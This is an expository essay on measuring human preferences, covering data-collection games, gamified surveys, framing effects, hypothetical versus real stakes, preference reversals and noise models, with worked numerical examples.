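In *Designing Games to Collect Human-Subject Data*, Gundry (2022) imagines a version of charades meant to reveal people's favorite ice cream. A player who prefers woodruff, a herb, may claim to like chocolate because chocolate is easier to mime, or because the previous player mimed woodruff.

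Suppose a correct guess earns 10 points, and the other players guess chocolate 80% of the time but woodruff only 30% of the time. The player can expect 8 points from chocolate and 3 from woodruff. In the logit formula, the extra 5 points count in favor of chocolate:

P(chocolate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(uC − uW + 5w)))

Here uC and uW are how much she likes chocolate and woodruff, λ is choice precision, and w is what a point is worth to her. If she likes woodruff 2 units more than chocolate and λ is 1, she names chocolate 12% of the time when she doesn't care about points, 18% when a point is worth 0.1 units to her, and 95% when it is worth 1 unit.

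When a game rewards answers with points, researchers can't subtract the effect of the reward afterwards, because they don't know how large the reward is, as they would if they paid a dollar per answer. Points have no exchange rate, and a competitive player may value them far more than another player does.

Designers of data-collection games usually deal with bad answers by checking them. Some compare different players' answers, and others, such as the makers of the protein-folding game Foldit, have a computer score each solution against known criteria, but neither method can verify that players actually prefer what they say they prefer.

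Players also care about things other than points. In Gundry and Deterding's model, a player weighs the fun of winning, the satisfaction of helping research, any outside rewards and social approval against the effort of answering. A player who cares about the research may therefore tell the truth even if she loses points. In Truth or Dare, someone may lie about an embarrassing preference even if the truth would earn her team more points. A game can also make honesty easier, because a player can say that she only gave an answer to win.

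### Intrinsic elicitation

Gundry and Deterding propose a remedy they call intrinsic elicitation, which builds the question into the game so that answering honestly never puts the player at a disadvantage.

1. Necessity: the player can't make the move without giving the kind of answer the researcher wants.
2. Centrality: that move is the best way to make progress in the game, so players keep using it.
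3. Veracity: an honest answer earns at least as much as any other answer and takes no more effort.

In the phone game Urbanopoly, players buy and trade real places in their city and earn virtual cash for entering information about them. The design falls short because a player who owns enough places can live off the rent and has little reason to enter information.

The third requirement is easy to meet in a test of ability. A long-jump contest rewards longer jumps, so coaches learn how far people can jump. With preferences, the designer doesn't know which answer is honest, so every answer has to earn the same and take the same effort. Gundry and Deterding give the example of a party game in which a player draws three cards naming personality traits and chooses one to act out. If the other players award points for the performances they like best, she will choose a likable trait, whatever her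 own personality. She will also avoid any traits that are harder to act.

The ice cream game breaks this rule because some flavors are easier to guess. One fix would be to let each player choose a flavor to sell from an ice cream van and then race the vans. If all the vans are equally fast, the only reason to pick chocolate is liking it.

Equal rewards also remove the strategy, which is a large part of the fun. Urbanopoly gives players the same reward for any rating of a photo. This protects honest ratings, but Gundry and Deterding complain that it leaves players with no challenge and no interesting decision. Equal rewards don't give players a reason to think about their answers, either. In the ice cream race, a player can click on any van and keep driving, whereas a careless answer under an incentive-compatible payment rule with real goods can leave a participant without something she wants.

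### A word-order game and a plain task

Gundry and Deterding (2022), in *Trading accuracy for enjoyment?*, tested a game built on these principles in a preregistered experiment with 96 people and a replication with 136. The task concerned adjective order. English speakers say "large red square" rather than "red large square" so reliably that researchers can predict what most people would say.

Players cleared colored blocks from a screen by clicking three words, such as "large", "red" and "square". The game removed the matching blocks whatever the word order, so every order earned the same points. It also shuffled the word buttons so that no order was easier to click on average. The comparison group used the same kind of buttons to describe one highlighted shape at a time, without points, levels or a limit on moves.

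An answer counted as accurate in the first experiment if it followed standard English order, and in the replication if it matched an order that the same person later judged grammatical. Gundry's thesis gives the averages.

| | First experiment, game | First experiment, plain task | Replication, game | Replication, plain task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.09 | 3.77 | 2.99 |
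| Accurate answers | 45% | 67% | 32% | 43% |

The game raised enjoyment by 0.70 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.73 in the replication. It lowered accuracy by 0.68 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the replication. Players were still much more accurate than someone clicking the words in random order, who would have been right about 17% of the time in the first experiment.

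A difference in instructions probably explains part of the gap in the first experiment, but not most of it. People doing the plain task were told to use the order that felt most correct to them, while players were not. The replication dropped this instruction, and the gap was still 0.54 standard deviations when Gundry scored the responses against standard English, as in the first experiment.

Gundry and Deterding's theory about winning can't explain the rest, because players gained nothing from a wrong word order. Perhaps the puzzle distracted them. They had to plan several moves ahead, and in the replication they took about 15 seconds per answer, compared with 10 for the plain task. A player who has spotted a cluster of red blocks may well click "red" first.

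These answers were also probably not false in any ordinary sense. In the replication, people followed their own grammatical judgments only 43% of the time even in the plain task. Clicking buttons is not much like speaking, and many participants may not have realized that anyone cared about the order.

In one of two follow-up experiments by Gundry, 107 people played the same game, introduced either as a game to play "however you like" or as an experimental task about grammar. Accuracy was 47% with the game label and 46% with the experiment label, and enjoyment hardly differed. The labels also didn't change how much people felt they were playing, so the experiment was a weak test of whether a playful attitude does harm.

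In the other, with 126 people, half saw a reminder on every level to enter the words in the order that felt most grammatical. Their accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for the rest (p = 0.04), and their enjoyment wasn't detectably lower. Asking for what the researcher wants seems to recover some of the lost accuracy. A preference game could similarly ask players to "choose the picture you like best", which doesn't hint at a right answer.

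The size of the loss may be quite different for preferences, because word order is a habit rather than a taste, and a player might pay more attention to a choice between two holidays than to the position of an adjective. But a preference game that follows the same principles has the same weakness, because the designer has deliberately made the player's answer irrelevant to her score. If she pays less attention to it as a result, choice precision falls and her preferences look weaker than they are.

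### Gamified surveys and players paid in game currency

Most market researchers who borrow from games keep the survey and add a few game elements, such as points or a theme. In *Effects of gamification on participation and data quality*, Cechanowicz and colleagues (2013) compared three gamified versions of a market research survey with the industry's standard version, using more than 600 participants. They found that game elements sometimes compromised people's answers, and they proposed designs that fixed the problem without losing the extra motivation.

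According to Gundry, reviews of gamified surveys and psychological tests have found that people tend to enjoy them more, but don't necessarily answer more carefully, skip fewer questions or finish more often. Several studies found no loss of data quality. He suggests that people still recognise the survey as a survey and answer it that way. If that is right, adding a theme is safer than building a whole game, although it may make the survey more enjoyable without improving the data.

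Researchers can also leave an existing game unchanged and reward its players for answering questions. GameLabel-10K, a 2024 dataset, did this in a mobile strategy game called Armchair Commander. Players compared pairs of images and earned in-game currency for good performance, which produced almost 10,000 answers covering about 7,000 image descriptions. This was a cheap way to reach people who were already playing. But because the currency helps players win wars in the game, they have a reason to answer quickly and to choose whatever counts as a good answer over the image they prefer.

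### A personality test in the form of a story

People might answer more honestly if a story hides which answers look good. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Gamified Assessment Tool for Antisocial Personality Traits*, tested this with 148 people in China. Participants played an employee at the end of a probation period who faces office conflicts and ethical dilemmas. A machine-learning model turned their choices into a score for traits such as deceitfulness and callousness. Participants also filled in an ordinary questionnaire about the same traits.

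Half of the participants read that their pay would rise from 9 to 15 yuan if their results showed that they were rational. This group scored lower on average on the questionnaire (2.07, compared with 2.20 for the others), which suggests that the money led people to present themselves as less antisocial. In the game, the two groups' averages were almost the same (2.16 and 2.19). Tang and colleagues conclude that answers in the game are hard to fake.

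The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The money had a significant effect on the questionnaire (p = 0.02) but not on the game (p = 0.71), and Tang and colleagues report no test of whether the two effects differed. They also kept only 148 of 200 responses after screening with lie-detection questions, which may have removed some of the people most inclined to fake. It isn't obvious what a "rational" employee would do in the story. Some players may have thought it rational to blame a colleague and others to own up, in which case the money could have changed many choices without changing the average.

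The test measured personality, but the same approach could also work for preferences, because players can't deliberately choose the answer that would benefit them if they can't tell which one it is. The researcher would then have to infer their preferences from choices about something else and show that the inference is right. Tang and colleagues did this by training their model to predict questionnaire scores, so any dishonest answers to those questionnaires could have distorted the game's scores.

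People found the game more interesting than the questionnaire but less pleasant, probably because the story always ends with the player losing the job. Even so, 79% said they would choose the game over a questionnaire in a future test for new employees.

### What the name of a game changes

In some experiments, changing only a game's name has changed how people played it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but the game was called the "Community Game" for some students and the "Wall Street Game" for others. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall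 Street Game. The name predicted students' choices far better than their reputations among people who knew them did.

It is tempting to conclude that the word "community" makes people more generous. But it could also make them expect more generosity from others. Suppose each player gets $4 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets $6 and leaves the other with nothing. A woman feels bad about betraying someone who cooperates, and would give up $3 to avoid that feeling. If p is the chance that her partner cooperates, the two choices are worth

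cooperating: 4p

defecting: (6 − 3)p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

The player should cooperate if she thinks the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If she expects cooperation 40% of the time when the game is called "Wall Street" and 60% of the time when it is called "Community", the name changes her choice even though she cares about money and betrayal as much as before. A researcher who used her choices to measure kindness would wrongly conclude that the name had changed how kind she is.

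Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name changes people's preferences or their beliefs about what others will do. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one player had a choice, and when the players moved one after the other. If the name had made people want to cooperate, it should still have mattered when a player did not need to guess what her partner would do. They conclude that such names change people's beliefs about others, not their preferences.

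This is good evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, though a small effect on preferences could have gone undetected. It also suggests that a name should matter less when someone chooses between two mugs, because she has no partner whose behavior she must predict. Consistent with this, Gundry's labels had no detectable effect in a puzzle that people played alone, but the participants may have ignored the labels. According to Gundry, an earlier experiment by Lieberoth found that people enjoyed a task much more when he presented it as a game. The participants had a game board in front of them the whole time, so they were unlikely to forget his description.

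A story, unlike a name, can give the player a role. In Urbanopoly, the player is a rich landlord, and she may buy a café she would never visit because a landlord would want the rent. Her purchase then reflects her idea of good business more than her taste in cafés.

### When a game is worth the trouble

Gundry and Deterding (2018), in *Validity Threats in Quantitative Data Collection With Games*, give several reasons for using games to collect data. People may play without being paid and keep going to the end, and popular online games already have huge audiences. The ESP Game attracted more than 13,000 players, who produced about 1.2 million image labels in four months. A computer can also record every click, and these recordings can show how long someone hesitated over a choice or what they looked at first, which a finished questionnaire can't.

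The people who play a particular game may not resemble the population the researcher wants to study. They also get better with practice, so their later choices may reflect skill. Changing one rule to see how preferences respond may also change the players' strategy. For example, adding a time limit to chess creates speed chess, which calls for different play, while a time limit in the shooting game Quake changes very little.

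Large numbers of players make up for some faults in a game but not others. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B. A careful survey of 100 people would estimate this share to within about 9 percentage points. A game with 10,000 players, a third of whom click at random, would estimate it at 63%, with a margin of error of about 1 point. That estimate is too low, but it still ranks A above B, and the game's size could be an advantage when there are dozens of images to rank. If the game also gave extra points for choosing B, it could rank B first, and adding players would only increase the researcher's confidence in the wrong order.

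Cheating doesn't always spoil a game's data. Researchers compared two citizen-science games in which players classified species. One was a simple game about classification, and the other was a fantasy adventure in which classifying was only a way to advance. Some players cheated in the adventure, but its classifications were not significantly less accurate than the simple game's. Gundry, however, interprets the comparison as a sign that full games produce less accurate data. The researchers could check the answers because each species has a correct classification. To check answers in a preference game, they would need other evidence of what the players like, such as their choices outside the game.

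## Separating preferences from reactions to incentives

A player who says "chocolate" in a guessing game may like chocolate, may want the points, or may be answering without much thought. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone. They have to change something, such as the price or reward, and assume something else stayed the same.

The logit formula makes the problem precise. If c is the incentive condition, such as a flat fee or a real sale, then

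log-odds of choosing A = λc(Δu + bc)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. Δu is the difference in utility between A and B, λc is choice precision in condition c, and bc is the incentive's pull toward A, in the same units as utility. bc is negative when the incentive pulls toward B.

An experiment with a single condition gives one number for the log-odds, which isn't enough to estimate the utility difference Δu, the precision and the pull of the incentive. Suppose two groups both have a Δu of 1 and the incentive has no pull. A group with a precision of 2 will choose A 88% of the time, and a group with a precision of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes a precision of 1 for both groups will infer utility differences of 2 and 0.5, and may report that the first group prefers A four times as strongly as the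 second. The 88% could also come from people who like A and B equally, have a precision of 1, and face an incentive with a pull of 2 toward A.

### Prices, tokens and repeated questions

If researchers assign people to incentive conditions at random, the groups will have similar tastes on average, so any systematic difference in their answers comes from the incentive. But researchers can't tell from that difference alone whether the incentive changed how precisely people answered or pulled them toward a particular answer. They can separate the two effects by also varying the price. For example, they could pay one group a flat fee for answering, reward another for matching other people's answers, and offer each person a mug at $5 or $7.

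| | Buy at $5 | Buy at $7 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 73% | 27% |
| Reward for matching | 82% | 62% |

With the flat fee, the log-odds fall from 1 to −1 as the price rises from $5 to $7, so precision is 1 per dollar and people are evenly split at $6. With the reward, the log-odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5 over the same range, so precision is 0.5 per dollar and people are evenly split at $8. The reward therefore halved precision and added $2 to the mug's apparent value. A researcher who had tried only the $5 price would have seen a difference of 9 percentage points but could not have worked out either change from it.

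To call $6 the mug's true value, the researcher must still assume that the flat fee doesn't raise or lower the values people state, and that the reward didn't make anyone like mugs more. Asking again after the reward has ended would reveal an increase in liking only if it lasted.

With induced values, the experimenter controls Δu instead. If a token with an induced value of $6 is on sale for $6, a participant who buys it neither gains nor loses, so any tendency to buy must come from the incentive or from a misunderstanding. Cason and Plott used a $2 card for this kind of test.

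In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) used a more elaborate version that induced attitudes to risk. Participants named prices for gambles over points, and their points determined their chance of winning a second lottery. The experimenters could make either caution or boldness the best strategy by changing how quickly that chance rose with points. One gamble gave a 25% chance of 40 points and otherwise 4 points. The right price for it was 13 points for someone neutral toward risk, 6.6 for someone induced to be cautious and 27.9 for someone induced to like risk.

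Participants with induced caution set prices that were 4.1 points too high on average when their pay didn't depend on the results, 3.5 points too high with low stakes and 2.1 with high stakes. Those with an induced liking for risk priced the gambles too low, by 4.0 points without stakes and 2.0 with either low or high stakes. So real stakes brought average prices closer to the right ones. They didn't consistently reduce the scatter, which shrank among the cautious and grew slightly among the bold. (The paid and unpaid sessions came from separate studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.)

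Researchers who use people's answers about a token to correct their answers about a real good must assume that the incentive affects both sets of answers equally. This assumption is often doubtful. For example, people who want to look generous may overstate what they would pay for a cleaner river, but they have no such reason to overstate what they would pay for a token.

Repeating a question also helps separate each person's inconsistency from differences between people. If 70% of a group choose a mug over a teapot, that could mean that 70% of them always choose the mug, or that everyone chooses it 70% of the time. If the researcher asks twice and the two answers are independent, nobody changes their answer in the first case, while 42% do in the second (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). But someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes her choices look less variable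 than they are. Repetition also can't detect a pull towards one answer, because a person with a steady reason to lie will tell the same lie twice.

### Combining stated and real choices

Researchers who have data on both hypothetical and real choices can fit one model to all of them, with the same utilities but a separate precision for each kind of choice. Suppose people choose between jars of honey that differ in price, size and whether they carry a sustainability label. The table shows how much each feature changes the log-odds of choosing a jar.

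| Feature | Hypothetical choices | Real choices |
|---|---|---|
| Price $1 higher | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Larger jar | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sustainability label | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Price and size both have twice the effect in the real choices, as we would expect if precision had doubled and nothing else had changed. The label's effect should then have risen to 1.2, but it fell to 0.4. Dividing each effect by the effect of a dollar removes the influence of precision. The larger jar is worth $2 in both kinds of choice, while the label is worth $3 in hypothetical choices and $1 in real ones. Under this model, $2 of the label's hypothetical value is therefore due to the lack of consequences.

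This only works if the stakes leave the relative importance of some features unchanged. Price is risky to rely on, since it is probably the feature people neglect most when they don't have to pay. In the example, the jar's size provides a check on price. If only the price and the label had varied, it would have been impossible to tell a rise in precision from greater attention to price.

Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, combine real choices with hypothetical evaluations to estimate how a change would affect what people choose. Their method can be applied even to a change that nobody has made yet. It doesn't require people's hypothetical answers to be accurate, but it does require them to predict real choices in a stable way.

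### When stakes change the effect of a label

To find out whether the stakes change the effect of something such as a label, Fitzgerald argues, researchers need a 2×2 design, which randomly varies both the label and the stakes. The outcome Y, here the price a person names, is

Y = α + β1D + β2S + β3(D × S) + error

D is 1 for people who see the label and 0 for everyone else, and S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. With real stakes, the label raises the price by β1. With hypothetical stakes, it raises the price by β1 + β3. The two kinds of hypothetical bias are therefore

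average bias = β2 + (share of people who see the label) × β3

interactive bias = β3

Suppose the average prices are as follows, and half of the people in each stakes condition see the label.

| | Without label | With label | Effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes | $4 | $6 | $2 |
| Hypothetical stakes | $5 | $5 | $0 |

Here β2 is 1 and β3 is −2, so the average bias is 1 + 0.5 × (−2), which is zero. A researcher who compared only the overall averages would conclude that stakes don't matter, even though the label's effect disappears without real stakes. Carelessness alone could produce this pattern if the prices came from a list running from $0 to $10.

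Fitzgerald re-analyzed three experiments that varied both whether the stakes were real or hypothetical and another condition. In the first, by Ceccato and colleagues, people divided €5 between an envelope for themselves and one for a stranger. The money started either in their own envelope, so they had to give, or in the stranger's, so they had to take. Participants transferred about 9 percentage points more of the money when the stakes were hypothetical. The estimated effect of the "give" version on transfers was about 9.5 points lower with hypothetical stakes than with real ones, but the margin of error runs from about −20 to +1.

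In the second, Fang and colleagues asked people to buy one of two strawberry yogurts or neither, and some of them shopped in a virtual-reality supermarket. Making the choices hypothetical raised the chance of buying a yogurt by 18 percentage points, but it changed the estimated effect of virtual reality by only 5 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way.

Purchases also varied less when stakes were hypothetical, and Fitzgerald takes this as evidence against the idea that real stakes reduce noise. But the standard deviation of yes-or-no answers depends on how many people say yes. A rise in purchases from 74% to 92%, for example, would by itself reduce it by about as much as Fitzgerald found. People who say yes to almost everything give uniform answers, so low variation doesn't show that they chose carefully.

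The third experiment, by Enke and colleagues, tested anchoring on factual questions, with an anchor made from digits of each person's birth year and phone number. Answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, were about 6 points higher without real stakes. The anchor's effect hardly changed, with an estimated difference of about 1 point between the stakes conditions for two anchors 50 points apart. However, everyone answered the unpaid question first, so practice could have affected the comparison.

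None of the three interactive biases differs significantly from zero at the 5% level, so these experiments are weak evidence that hypothetical stakes often distort treatment effects. They are better evidence that the average bias predicts the interactive bias poorly, which the algebra already implies. Brzozowicz and Krawczyk's mug sales are a more convincing example of distortion, because a high anchor raised hypothetical prices far more than real ones.

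Interactive bias is also hard to detect. In a 2×2 experiment with equal groups, its standard error is twice that of the average bias, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Fitzgerald concludes that economists should keep using real stakes, and that those with small budgets should pay for a random selection of answers or participants. He admits that most studies of random payment have also measured only the average bias.

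### Comparing groups of people

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Fitzgerald gives the example of a study that used hypothetical questions and found physicians less averse to financial risk than students. If real money makes students more cautious but doesn't affect physicians, the true gap is larger than the study found. This could happen even if stakes make little difference on average.

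Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing It All Back Home*, compared real and imaginary payments among 3,000 people chosen to represent the US population. They told 2,000 of them that one participant in ten would be paid, and the other 1,000 that the money was imaginary. Participants decided whether to compete in a counting task, solved nine visual puzzles and played a game in which they could earn more by lying. In this game, each person thought of a number from 1 to 10, saw a random number and said whether the two matched. Reporting a match earned $20 and reporting no match earned $10, and nobody could check the answer.

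| | Hypothetical stakes | Real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to compete | 57.2% | 48.1% |
| Claimed that the numbers matched | 18.6% | 31.4% |

If everyone were honest, about 10% would report a match. People with real stakes solved about half a puzzle more on average and spent 32% to 49% longer on each word of the instructions.

Janas and colleagues then compared men with women, richer people with poorer ones, graduates with non-graduates, and older people with younger ones on all three measures. In 6 of these 12 comparisons, the paid and unpaid samples led to different conclusions. For example, willingness to compete and dishonesty were related to income only in the paid sample. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, especially since the unpaid sample was half as large, which made modest differences harder to detect.

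Comparing real and hypothetical stakes is also less informative in the lying game, because the $10 gain from lying is part of the temptation that the game is supposed to measure. An honest answer under hypothetical stakes is weak evidence that a person would resist real money.

### Preference reversals

Researchers can also get conflicting answers by changing the task without changing the stakes. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of gambles and, separately, to name a price for each gamble. Each pair had a P-bet, which offered a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, which offered a low chance of a large prize. Many people showed preference reversals, choosing one gamble but pricing the other higher. Berg and colleagues report the counts from the first experiment.

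| | P-bet priced higher | $-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| P-bet chosen | 88 | 441 |
| $-bet chosen | 32 | 477 |

People chose one gamble but priced the other higher 45.6% of the time. They did this in 83% of cases when they chose the P-bet and 6% when they chose the $-bet.

Could people with stable preferences produce this table by making mistakes? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the idea with a model that has a separate error rate for each task. Let q be the share of people who really prefer the P-bet, r the chance of a mistake when choosing, and s the chance of a mistake when pricing. The share who choose the P-bet and also price it higher is then

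q(1 − r)(1 − s) + (1 − q)rs

The first part is people who prefer the P-bet and make no mistakes, and the second is people who prefer the $-bet and make two. Similar formulas give the other three shares. If a, b, c and d are the shares in the table, reading across each row in turn, the model implies that

q(1 − q) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

For Lichtenstein and Slovic's data, the right side of the equation is 0.29. But q(1 − q) can never exceed 0.25, its value when people are evenly split, so no combination of stable preferences and independent mistakes fits the table.

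Real payments barely reduce the number of reversals, but they change the pattern. Berg and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found reversals in 41% of unpaid cases and 36% of paid ones. The error model did not fit the unpaid data but fitted the paid data exactly, with 24% of people preferring the P-bet and error rates of 33% in choices and 9% in prices. Playing out the gambles, so that people saw what they would have won, had a similar effect in a new experiment without payments tied to results. Reversals stayed at about 40%, but the data no longer clearly contradicted the model.

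An exact fit is limited evidence for the model. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely, and the model has three parameters. It will therefore fit perfectly whenever the solution falls within the possible range. Someone who doubts that people choose the wrong one of two simple gambles a third of the time can reasonably reject the explanation. The new experiment also had only about 140 observations in each of the two unpaid conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate failure of the model.

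Most reversal experiments pair gambles with nearly equal average payoffs, so many people may not care much which one they get. Berg and colleagues got better evidence by inducing participants' attitudes to risk. When they induced caution and paid for results, the P-bet, which offers a likely but small win, was clearly the better choice, and reversals fell to 16%.

### Choices and prices with different amounts of noise

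Independent mistakes can make choices and prices disagree even if the mistakes in each task are as likely to go up as down. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out what to expect from people with stable preferences when one task is noisier than the other.

Suppose a lottery is worth $12 to a woman, but normally distributed random disturbances affect her answers. Their standard deviation is $4 when she makes choices and $2 when she states values. She will answer as follows.

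| Sure payment on offer | Chance she chooses it over the lottery | Chance she values the lottery below it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 31% | 16% |
| $12 | 50% | 50% |
| $14 | 69% | 84% |

Noise pushes the participant's choices toward 50%. A researcher who offered only $10 would conclude that she is more cautious when choosing than when stating values, and one who offered only $14 would conclude the opposite. Her preference is the same at every amount. Earlier researchers took equal percentages as the sign of stable preferences, but here the percentages are equal only at $12.

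O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and stated values. People favored the safer option more often when choosing than when stating values in 72% of the earlier experiments and 80% of the recent ones. In the recent data, about 70% of the answers came from questions where the average stated value implied that fewer than half of people would choose the safer option. Noisier choices would make people look more cautious in those questions, so noise presumably explains part of the usual finding.

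The next table shows how often the data reject stable preferences under different assumptions about noise.

| Assumption | Earlier experiments rejected | Recent experiments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Noise is identical in both tasks | 67% | 55% |
| Noise and preferences are symmetric and unrelated | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is symmetric and unrelated to preferences | 9% | 0.5% |
| Noise is symmetric | 3% | 0% |

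Under the assumption in the second row, the two percentages can differ but must be on the same side of 50%. Under the assumption in the last row, they can differ by up to 50 percentage points, because people who prefer the lottery may make noisy choices while people who prefer the sure payment give noisy valuations.

These tests are very easy to pass. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people chose the P-bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time. Those results would pass even the test in the second row, since 51% is not significantly above half. The same data fail the error model's test because it also uses how each person's choice relates to their prices.

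O'Donoghue and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they used such links in the recent data. They estimated choices and valuations jointly, allowing separate noise for each and assuming that noise and preferences were normally distributed. This time they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in both tasks for about 80% of 84 sets of questions, but the differences had no consistent direction. When people compared a sure payment with a two-outcome lottery, they were more cautious in choices. When the lottery had three outcomes, they were more cautious in valuations. When they compared two lotteries, neither task made them reliably more cautious.

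Some of these rejections may be due to the assumption of normal distributions. The median stated value was $2.77 above the mean, so the distribution was lopsided.

Linked data can also mislead if we assume that people will choose a sure payment equal to their stated value half the time. Suppose the average stated value of a lottery is $14 and one man says $20. His unusually high answer is likely to contain an upward error, so the lottery is probably worth less than $20 to him, and he should take a sure $20 more than half the time. Likewise, people who state an unusually low value should take a sure payment of that size less than half the time. In the recent data, people offered roughly the value they had stated took the payment 63% of the time when their stated value was above average, as predicted, but also 55% of the time when it was below average. The 55% figure is hard to reconcile with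 stable preferences and symmetric noise.

### A bet that changes the question

Researchers sometimes add a paid question to check whether people meant their unpaid answers. The check is only useful if both questions ask the same thing. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, asked 241 people about four imaginary reasoners who were either fast and intuitive or slow and deliberate, and either very accurate or very inaccurate. Participants ranked the four from most to least intelligent. Then they could bet on one of them to solve a reasoning problem, and would win £1 if that person succeeded. (There were no such reasoners, and everyone received the £1.)

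In total, 76.8% of participants bet on the accurate deliberator and 21.6% on the accurate intuitive reasoner. Of those who had ranked the deliberator higher, 86.6% bet on the deliberator, but only 46.4% of those who had ranked the intuitive reasoner higher bet on the intuitive reasoner. De Neys and Raoelison conclude that the preference for deliberation became stronger when money was at stake.

Intelligence is different from the chance of solving a particular problem. A participant may well think that someone who reaches the right answer at once is more intelligent, but that someone who takes more time is more likely to solve a given problem. She can then rank the first person higher for intelligence and bet on the second without having changed her opinion of either.

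Noise could also explain the numbers. In the two-error model, suppose 84% of people really favor the deliberator in both tasks, and everyone has an 18% chance of making a mistake when ranking and a 10% chance when betting. Then 77% would bet on the deliberator. He would get bets from 87% of those who ranked him higher, but only 47% of those who ranked the intuitive reasoner higher would bet on the intuitive reasoner. This second group is less consistent because a larger share of its members ranked the two reasoners by mistake.

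The bet doesn't measure how strong the preference is either. Participants knew that both leading candidates were very accurate, so even a slight belief that slow thinkers are more reliable would decide the bet. To isolate the effect of money, the researchers could have asked all participants which candidate was most likely to solve the problem, and paid a random half of them for a correct prediction. A similar check for intelligence would need an agreed test of intelligence.

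### Are there preferences to recover?

All of these methods assume that people have a preference before anyone asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to doubt this, and many psychologists agree that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the question makes prominent. Someone pricing a gamble may start from the size of the prize, since prices and prizes are both amounts of money, and adjust too little for the low chance of winning. When choosing between two gambles, the same person may look first at which one she is more likely to win. Both answers are sincere, but neither is an imprecise measure of a value she already held. Wallis and Friedman had a similar worry about the woman who compared imaginary hats and shoes for Thurstone.

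If this is right, Δu also depends on the condition, and the formula becomes

log-odds of choosing A = λc(Δuc + bc)

Choices can then reveal only the sum of Δuc and bc. Varying the price still measures that sum in dollars, but how to divide it into a preference and a reaction to the incentive becomes a matter of definition.

Noise can explain the simplest evidence that people construct their preferences, but the richer data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analyzed often contradict stable preferences even when noise is allowed for. The explanation based on prizes doesn't obviously account for these data either, because it gives no clear reason why people would be more cautious in valuations when a lottery has three outcomes. However, O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that any rejection of stable preferences could be due to their assumptions about noise.

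A second reply is that people don't make up their answers from nothing. In the recent experiments, the correlation between the preferences behind choices and those behind valuations was typically at least 0.3 to 0.4, and could be much higher because noise lowers the measured correlation. A person's habits in constructing answers might produce some of this correlation, but it is hard to explain if each task creates a new preference.

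Constructing preferences on the spot probably matters most when people are nearly indifferent or have never thought about the options before. People already prefer $100 to $1, and preference reversals became much rarer when Berg and colleagues gave people a strong reason to prefer one gamble. Shoppers similarly tend to know what they would pay for their usual coffee, but someone may have no price in mind for a cleaner river until an interviewer asks for one.

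Raising the stakes does not necessarily reveal the true preference. In *How Real is Hypothetical* (2024), Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues found that the Allais paradox grew stronger when they raised the stakes. If larger stakes only made people more careful in pursuing preferences that fit expected utility theory, the paradox should have weakened. Larger stakes may change how people think about certainty, in which case the answers at $10 and at $1,000 both reflect genuine preferences.

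Researchers can still measure constructed preferences if they specify which decision they want to predict. A shop that wants to know how many mugs it will sell should study people who can really buy one at a posted price, because its customers will construct their preferences in the same setting. There is often no such setting for valuing a cleaner river. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations, which at least shows how much the answer depends on the question. If the two disagree, averaging them makes sense only if there is some reason to think the errors cancel out.

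## Predictive models trained on choice experiments

Researchers also use people's choices to train models that predict what other people will choose. Such a model learns whatever produced the answers, including carelessness. In the best-documented case, one team collected choices between gambles from students in laboratories, and another collected them from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Models that predicted one group's choices well did much worse on the other's.

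### Gambles in the laboratory and online

The laboratory data come from two competitions, in 2015 and 2018, to predict people's choices between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes 694,500 choices by 926 people, mostly students at two Israeli universities, across 270 problems. The winning entry in 2018 combined machine learning with the predictions of a psychological model called BEAST. The only entry that ignored behavioral theory came 16th out of 20, probably because a few hundred problems are too few for a computer to learn from without behavioral theory to guide it.

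*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced choices13k, a dataset collected on Mechanical Turk. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 gamble problems.

| | Competition data | choices13k |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per person | 30 | 20 |
| Choices per problem | 25 | 10 |
| Feedback on outcomes | From the sixth choice in every problem | In 16 of the 20 problems |
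| Fixed pay | Show-up fee | $0.75 |
| Pay for choices | Outcome of one random choice | 10% of one random outcome, or nothing if it was negative |

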